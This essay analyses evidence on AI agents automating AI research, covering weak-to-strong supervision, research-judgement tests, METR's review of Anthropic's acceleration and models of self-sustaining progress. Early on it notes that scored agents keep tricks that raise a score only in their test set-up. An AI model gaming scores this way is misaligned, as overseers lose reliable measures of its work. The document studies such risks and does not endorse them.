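The best test of design so far concerns a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one and looking for methods that bring out as much of the stronger model's ability as possible.

The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

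$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings. With the example's floor and ceiling, the researchers' method would have scored 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%.

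The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, while two people working full time for a week put in about 80. But the agents' computing power cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 per hour of work, so a company could easily afford the extra hours.

A more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. One likely reason is that agents that get a score for every attempt can keep whatever raises it, including tricks that work only in that set-up. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and a good part of research is finding a problem that matters and a score that can't be raised in useless ways.

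Fast scoring can also make up for a lack of foresight. Cunningham and Shetty describe a project called autoresearch, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Roughly 97% of the changes didn't help, but this hardly mattered because each training run took only about five minutes. If each test had taken a month, trying all 700 one after another would have taken 58 years, and the agent would have needed to know in advance which changes were worth trying.

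Chan and colleagues cite an early proof of concept in which an automated system chose its own research ideas, ran the experiments, and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept less finished work than the main conference does, so the result is evidence that AI can complete the whole process, but not that it picks important questions.

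### Choosing what to work on

Research judgement is the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. It is the hardest kind of research work to test, because nobody knows what would have happened if a company had worked on something else.

Anthropic tried to measure, on a small scale, how well models choose the next step in research. The team looked through real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what each would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the ideas of Claude Opus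 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

The choice of moments favours the models. Suppose two equally good researchers each take a wrong turn at one decision in five, independently of each other. If we look only at the moments when the first went wrong, the second will have chosen well at four out of five of them and will look far superior despite being equally good. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

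The company also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong. There the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. If every decision were either a detour or a strong step, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong steps, about 68% of the researcher's decisions would have to be detours for the model to win half the time overall. This calculation slightly understates the model's judgement, because an equally good suggestion doesn't count as a win. Still, the 64% result doesn't show that models have better judgement than researchers.

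The increase between models is more informative, since both were tested on the same 129 moments. The rise from 51% to 64% represents about 17 more wins, which is probably more than luck, though not by a wide margin. The judge's verdicts are also hard to check, because only the researcher's path was carried out.

Anthropic argues that everyday research is largely a series of small decisions like these, so an agent that gets them right could eventually run a whole investigation. That seems reasonable for an investigation with a clear end, such as finding the cause of a crash. It is less convincing for choosing a research programme, because the project can still waste a year even if each step is sensible.

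Other evidence on judgement is mixed. Chan and colleagues point to work in which AI predicted which research ideas would succeed more accurately than human experts did, in at least some situations, but models struggled with METR's task of designing new AI tests. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Use grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This may reflect researchers' preferences more than agents' abilities, since a researcher who enjoys choosing the direction has little reason to delegate it. A decision also takes far fewer words than a program, so even an agent that made every decision would mostly write other things.

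Anthropic thinks progress may not depend much on this missing ability. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is probably right about how researchers spend most of their time. However, the company reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. As ideas become easier to carry out, it matters more which ones get the limited supply of chips.

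The company also replies that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. That could well be true, but judgement is harder to train than execution because its results come late and are ambiguous, as with running a company.

### How much of the work agents lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work. A separate copy of Claude then rated AI's role in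 that work on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, meaning it could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervised. Chan and colleagues put the March figure at 1%. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

Steady improvement could have produced the rise from 1% to 26% in five months, because the index changes only when a task moves from "AI collaborates" to "AI leads". If agents needed a little less guidance every month in all kinds of work, many tasks might cross that line within a few months of each other. The index also doesn't measure how important the tasks are. If the remaining 74% includes most decisions about direction, people still determine much of what the other 26% is for.

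Even so, the change is hard to dismiss, because most employees in an earlier Anthropic survey said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work and usually supervised Claude actively.

OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, so it includes time agents spend on bad ideas. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations under which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

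Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" like these, and that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast it.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had access to internal data. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that AI speeds up the work mainly by helping researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

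In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why agents may take the easy gains first

An agent can make discoveries and still be unable to replace the people it works with. Cunningham and Shetty explain this by comparing the agent to an apple-picking robot that is fast and cheap but reaches only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. Each apple is a possible improvement to some piece of AI technology, and the low apples are the ones the agent can find.

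If $\lambda$ is the share of the apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

Here $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

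Suppose robots, standing in for AI agents, can reach 60% of the apples on a tree, and people have already picked half of the fruit at every height. Half of the original crop remains, 30% within the robots' reach and 20% above it. The robots quickly pick the 30% and then have nothing left to do. Running them for another month, or running twice as many, adds almost nothing. A better model that can reach 80% of the apples picks another 10% and then stops too.

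A sensible company would therefore use both agents and people. In the model, if agents find low apples ten times as cheaply as people do, the company should use only agents on an untouched tree until they have found about 93% of the apples within their reach, then spend any further money on people. Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that agents in March 2026, before running out of ideas, could improve a well-studied program as much as a professional could in a week to a month.

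Cunningham and Shetty take some of their evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, making training about 32 times as fast. By April 2026, only four of the records listed help from AI systems. Of the two they describe, one replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%, and the other combined two operations on the graphics chip and saved about 0.9%. At 1% per record, matching the competition's total speedup would take around 345 records instead of 77.

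The largest human contributions were more original. Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's connections during training, cut the time by 21%, and developers have since used it for models with up to a trillion parameters. Another record used a design from 2015 research on image recognition and saved 8%. But many human records were shallow too. One involved little more than changing a setting from 30 to 15, and another saved 32% by combining known techniques. Large gains don't always require a clever idea, so agents limited to ordinary ideas could still find some valuable ones.

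The model also suggests that agents will first take over the work of improving prompts and scaffolds, where tests are cheap and quick. Pre-training should be harder for them, because testing whether a change still works in a large model is expensive.

There are reasons not to take the model too literally. It covers only what agents do by themselves, not the help they give researchers, which METR considers the main source of the speed-up at Anthropic. The speedrun evidence also predates GPT-6. AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in November suggests that newer models can solve some very hard problems, at least in mathematics.

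The rapidly diminishing returns that the model predicts aren't visible in overall progress either. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. Cunningham and Shetty plausibly answer that companies release new models so often that the bursts blend together, and that people keep making discoveries that give agents something new to improve. If so, progress could look smooth even though each generation of agents soon gets stuck.

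In AI research, agents can improve themselves through their own discoveries, since better algorithms make better agents. Whether this continues without human help depends on how many new discoveries each improvement makes possible. Suppose each discovery raises the agents' capability by half a unit. If every additional unit of capability makes three new discoveries possible, one unit of improvement leads to another 1.5, then 2.25, and progress accelerates. If later units each make only one new discovery possible, the same initial improvement leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and progress soon stops.

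## When AI improving AI would speed itself up

Whether agents' discoveries would lead to more and more discoveries depends partly on quantities that AI companies could in principle measure. Cunningham and colleagues used such quantities to model this feedback. With the data available in September 2026, they calculated that the feedback was seemingly getting stronger but probably still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without additional people or chips.

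### The loop and its threshold

The model centres on algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability. If a new method halves the computing power needed, algorithmic efficiency doubles. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it about 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

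The feedback goes round in three steps:

1. Better algorithms raise capability, because the same chips can train a better model.
2. Greater capability raises research effort, which combines the work of people and AI agents with the computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces more discoveries, which make the algorithms better still.

Past discoveries also affect new ones directly. Researchers can build on them, but each one also leaves fewer easy ideas to find.

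Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each step by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more research effort leads to 0.8% more discoveries a month, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to effort is 0.8. The elasticities of successive steps multiply, and those of separate routes add.

Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ be the elasticities of the three steps in the list, and let $d$ be the direct elasticity of new discoveries with respect to past ones. Progress speeds up by itself if the total elasticity of new discoveries with respect to algorithmic efficiency is more than 1:

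$$\mathcal{E}=d+s_1s_2s_3>1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries, and the product is their indirect effect through AI. The threshold is 1 because each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has to add twice as much as the one before, so if discoveries also come exactly twice as fast, the next doubling takes just as long. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

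Some invented numbers show how sensitive the result is. Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4, 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.5%, and 1% more effort yields 0.8% more discoveries. Everything then depends on how much research effort a gain in capability adds:

| Extra research effort from 1% more capability | Total elasticity | Length of each doubling compared with the last | If the first doubling takes a year |
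|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | Progress keeps slowing down |
| 2% | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | The series ends after about 7.7 years |
| 4% | 2.0 | Half as long | The series ends after 2 years |

The third column is $2^{1-\mathcal{E}}$. A series "ends" when the formula reaches infinity.

As with a nuclear chain reaction, passing the threshold doesn't have to cause a sudden takeoff. With a total elasticity of 1.2, the first five doublings take 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 and 6.9 months. After almost four years of self-sustaining acceleration, the next doubling still takes six months. With an elasticity of 1.01, the whole series of doublings would take about 145 years.

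### Where planning comes in

Planning helps turn an AI's capability into research effort. An agent that plans well runs fewer useless experiments and needs less supervision, so the same number of people and chips get more research done. In the table, an AI whose planning improved quickly along with its other abilities might add 2% or 4% to research effort, rather than 1%, for every 1% gain in capability.

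But a single improvement in planning isn't enough for acceleration to last. Suppose a new scaffold doubles research effort overnight while the total elasticity stays at 0.8. The next doubling takes about seven months instead of a year, but each one after that takes 15% longer than the one before, and the fifth takes a year again. To sustain the acceleration, planning and the other research abilities must keep improving as the algorithms do.

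Acceleration may also stop if AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they make that stage free, the total cost only halves, so overall efficiency can't more than double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help much more with some parts of training than others.

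The loop requires AI to get better only at the skills used to improve algorithms, such as writing and testing code. Those skills might improve at an accelerating rate while others, such as running a company, improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. It could still become general if the agents discovered, for example, a way for models to learn new skills from far less data.

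### Estimating the strength of the loop

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors:

$$r\times s_2\times s_1>1,\qquad r=\frac{s_3}{1-d}$$

If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the returns to research effort, $r$, are the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. The team estimated that efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, so $r$ is about 1.

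They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past models suggest that about 15% better algorithms add one point. If $r$ is 1, a lasting 15% increase in research effort eventually makes the algorithms about 15% better, and so adds one more point. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15%. (Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.)

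The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

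The estimate of a fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures only the gain in what people produce, and people are only one input to research. Both problems suggest that the true figure is below 9%.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit from each point was probably rising. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those last eight would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. This calculation assumes the fourfold estimate is accurate, but it shows that the average is weak evidence about the latest models.

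The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth a year, which would raise $r$ to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than the team assumed, $r$ may be lower and the threshold higher. The calculation is a reasonable first estimate, but it can't establish which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

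### What would happen after full automation

Older work is mostly about what would happen once AI could do all the research. In an example from *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a single AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, it has found enough improvements to halve the computing power an AI researcher needs, so the same chips can now run two.

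If the second halving takes six papers, two AI researchers need three months to write them. If the third takes 18 papers, four AI researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down because ideas get harder to find, and the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers. But if the second halving takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the same researchers need 1.5 months and then 1.1 months. The full series of halvings then ends after eight months.

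Eth and Davidson define $r$ as the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles. After full automation, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Even if progress slows down, it could be very fast at first. If the first doubling after full automation took one month and $r$ were 0.7, AI software would become about 30 times as good within a year. If $r$ were 3 and the first doubling also took one month, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before, so even an unlimited number of doublings would take less than three months in total.

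Epoch AI had already estimated $r$ in several fields by comparing how quickly algorithms improved with how quickly the number of people working on them grew. Eth and Davidson cite its central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They guessed that $r$ for AI overall was between 1 and 4. The upper part of that range deserves less weight because it depends on rough allowances for improvements that the data left out, such as better scaffolds.

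Later estimates are similar. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. The highest was for language models, with a 90% range of about 1.1 to 3.2. In the other two fields, the range extended below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

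Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses relevant work in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly during the period they studied, so some of the progress that seems to come from better ideas may have come from more chips, in which case the estimate of $r$ is too high. But leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training would make the estimate too low. A value somewhat above 1 seems the best guess, but it is uncertain.

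Chan and colleagues used the averages of Ho and Whitfill's results to project what would follow full automation. In those averages, 1% more research labour leads to 1.40% more discoveries, while the direct effect of past discoveries is almost zero (−0.01). If research labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the total elasticity is

$$-0.01+1.40\times 1=1.39$$

Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, a recent doubling time, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

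The same formula reaches infinity about two months later, so it must stop being accurate before then. It may also start too slowly, because it assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes as long as one does now. A fully automated company might have the equivalent of millions of researchers. If that shortened the first doubling to one month, all nine would take less than four months. Both results assume that $r$ stays the same and that shortages of computing power or data don't slow progress.

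### Why partial automation gives a different answer

Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loop of AI improving AI was still too weak to speed itself up, while Chan and colleagues project a tenfold acceleration. The two results are compatible because they describe different stages of automation.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. Each point raises research effort by 9%, so the doubling raises it by about 47%, compounded. After full automation, Chan and colleagues assume that the same doubling raises research labour by 100%, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number at twice the productivity. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes the same assumption.

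How much of an increase is enough depends on $r$:

| Returns to research effort ($r$) | Increase in research effort that sustains the loop when algorithmic efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 78% |
| 1.9 | 44% |

If $r$ were really 1.9, even the present 47% would be just enough. If it were 1.2, AI would have to contribute considerably more than it does now, but companies could still pass the threshold before automating everything. (The comparison is rough, because Ho and Whitfill counted only human labour and Cunningham and colleagues also counted computing power.)

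This also means that full automation wouldn't necessarily cause a jump. As AI takes over more of the work, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency should raise research effort by a larger percentage, perhaps 47% at first, then 60%, then 80%. Acceleration would then start gradually at some point before full automation. A jump is more likely if AI can't work without people until it gains one last ability, such as research judgement.

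### Better AI and cheaper AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into many kinds of task. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on the tasks it can do with a given amount of computing power. Dividing research this way avoids the odd implication, which follows from treating a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the workforce, that enough mediocre researchers could replace any brilliant one.

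In this model, AI speeds up its own improvement only if it gets cheaper to run and learns to do more kinds of task, both quickly enough. If it only gets cheaper, the tasks that people still have to do eventually limit progress. If it only learns more kinds of task, a company has to spread the same chips over more work. A company with enough chips to run 1,000 agents can still run only 1,000 after automating twice as many tasks.

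Each condition has its own version of $r$, which must be above 1. Tadepalli estimated the return for efficiency at 1.07 and the return for capability at 3.45, with very wide ranges around both:

| | Estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of 200,000 simulations that passed both tests, with inputs drawn from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. As Tadepalli points out, it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast AI was becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

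This seems to make planning less important. Tadepalli measured progress in capability with METR's time horizons, which depend partly on planning, and found that this progress comfortably passed the test. On this view, how fast existing abilities get cheaper matters most, and longer plans aren't what is missing.

There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. The first is how Tadepalli converts time horizons into the share of research that is automated. If research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still had to do half of the work, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. But agents have done much worse on ordinary research at AI companies than on METR's tasks. If horizons on real research grew only a third as fast, the return for capability would fall from 3.45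 to about 1.15, hardly better than the return for efficiency.

Second, Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency. If an agent already chooses its own experiments and learns to choose them twice as well, it gets more research out of the same chips. Better planning can therefore help with both conditions. The model accounts for AI becoming far better than people at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency of this kind.

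### How long each round takes

The formulas so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. A company has to design a model, train it and start using it before the model can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it greatly changes the result.

In the earlier case, with a total elasticity of 2, the series of doublings ends after two years. If each round instead takes three months, and a new model can contribute only once its round is complete, algorithmic efficiency after two years is about 5.4 times its starting level rather than infinite. A year later it is about 575 times that level. Growth still accelerates sharply, but later, and with rounds of fixed length efficiency never becomes infinite in a finite time, however strong the feedback. According to Ord, it could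 do so only if the rounds kept getting shorter and their length approached zero fast enough.

An agent can complete some rounds in seconds or minutes by rewriting its own scaffold, but it will probably run out of such improvements unless the underlying model improves as well. Better pre-training can take months, and new chipmaking equipment can take decades. Ord therefore expects useful rounds to shorten only to some minimum length. Progress would speed up as AI replaced slower human work, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as it approached other limits.

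Ord also shows that measuring an elasticity above 1 doesn't determine what happens next. In the series with doublings of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, which never reaches infinity, the elasticity stays above 1 but keeps falling toward it. An elasticity above 1 could also fall below 1 later, and one below 1 today could rise. A measured value is some evidence about the future, but Ord recommends also tracking how it changes and how far companies can shorten their rounds.

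A takeoff could be dangerous without passing any of these thresholds. If AI sped up progress tenfold and the speed-up never grew, a company would still make a decade's worth of progress every year.

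## Whether AI progress has already sped up

AI has probably begun to speed up its own development, though by far less than tenfold. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was causing most of the speed-up. The evidence that progress got faster is fairly good, but the cause is much harder to establish, partly because Anthropic has kept most of the relevant evidence secret.

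### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on the condition that the company could redact anything non-public. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and its conclusions about risk did depend on it. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have resolved the question.

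Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public part. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free tokens.

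The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company hasn't released. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The pseudonymous analyst dprkay puts the new trend at 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

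That interval leaves out most of the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. With other analysis choices, METR got factors from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR estimates a factor of about two, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so research judgement may be improving more slowly.

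Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

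### A lasting acceleration or a late catch-up

A single big improvement can look like faster progress. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and one new model adds an extra 10. The index rises by 25 points that year, but the next year it goes back to rising by 15.

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that view hard to defend. When dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos and also let the slope change, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. This fit suggests both a jump and a more modest acceleration.

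*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers the best rival explanation, arguing that Anthropic may have benefited from reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then continued at that faster rate. Anthropic's progress did much the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were too weak at the time. If each company has sped up only once, coding agents may not be needed to explain Anthropic's speed-up either.

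Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of AI ability has been faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict. The best fit overall uses separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Industry-wide growth can also speed up just because a faster-growing company makes up more of the total. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate has been rising toward tenfold as Anthropic's share increases.

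METR accepts part of the rival explanation. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's other figures fit this distinction between the original and current acceleration. In March 2026, about five months after the trend steepened, Claude led only 1% of the company's research and development, compared with 26% in August. AI is unlikely to have caused most of the original acceleration, but it could well have kept progress fast after the first gains from reinforcement learning ran out. METR's reasons for the 80% estimate are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how well it ruled out nostalgebraist's account.

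### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The argument has three steps:

1. **From capability to algorithms.** Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, better algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.
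2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times the labour, because output grows with the square root of labour. A range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9.
3. **From the start of the speed-up to now.** Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so it takes more and more labour to maintain the new pace. After several months, the requirement may have risen to about 10.

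The first two steps fit into a pair of formulas. Let $m$ be the speed-up in overall progress, $\sigma$ the share of ordinary progress that came from algorithms, and $\alpha$ the weight of labour compared with experiments. Then algorithms have to improve $M$ times as fast, which takes $L$ times the labour:

$$M=1+\frac{m-1}{\sigma},\qquad L=M^{1/\alpha}$$

With both $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ at one half, the range that METR considers plausible gives very different results:

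| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 times |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9 times |
| 3.0 | 5.0 | 25 times |

The labour needed to double the pace also depends on the other assumptions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. If it accounted for 80% of ordinary progress, doubling the pace would take about five times the labour. If experiments mattered more than labour, with $\alpha=0.3$, it would take 39 times the labour instead of the nine times in the table. These results support Cotra's view that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten.

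A tenfold gain in this sense is like having every researcher think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast, which is worth far more than ten times the staff. Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May, it criticised the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noted that people are bad at estimating their own gains. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely. Better models since then may have made it more likely, but twelvefold is probably still not the best guess.

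Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Crossing it requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

### Sooner, or more explosive?

If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious, and considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will automate research sooner but moderate evidence that progress will then explode.

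The moderate part comes from looking at the feedback loop in three stages:

- **Capability to labour** looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because AI added a great deal of research labour during only two years' worth of progress on the index.
- **Labour to total research effort** looks slightly stronger. Progress doubled even though growth in training compute didn't speed up, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace.
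- **Research effort to capability** looks a bit stronger, since some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier.

Sceptics who deny that AI caused the speed-up need another explanation. Unless hiring or growth in computing power for experiments also sped up, their explanation has to be that each unit of research effort now produces more progress than before. More productive research would also strengthen the feedback loop. In reply, nostalgebraist could argue that reinforcement learning was a rich but limited source of improvement, so research may have been unusually productive only temporarily.

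Even if Cotra's tenfold figure is right, the loop may not be able to sustain itself. If labour and experiments count equally, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the research effort. Spread over 29 index points, that increase is roughly 4% per point, or 8% if it all came in the second half of the year. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, lasting acceleration requires about 15% per point, or about 7% if returns to research are twice as high as they assumed. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace and still be below the threshold.

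### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text before it has had any reinforcement learning. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, the loss over $N$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

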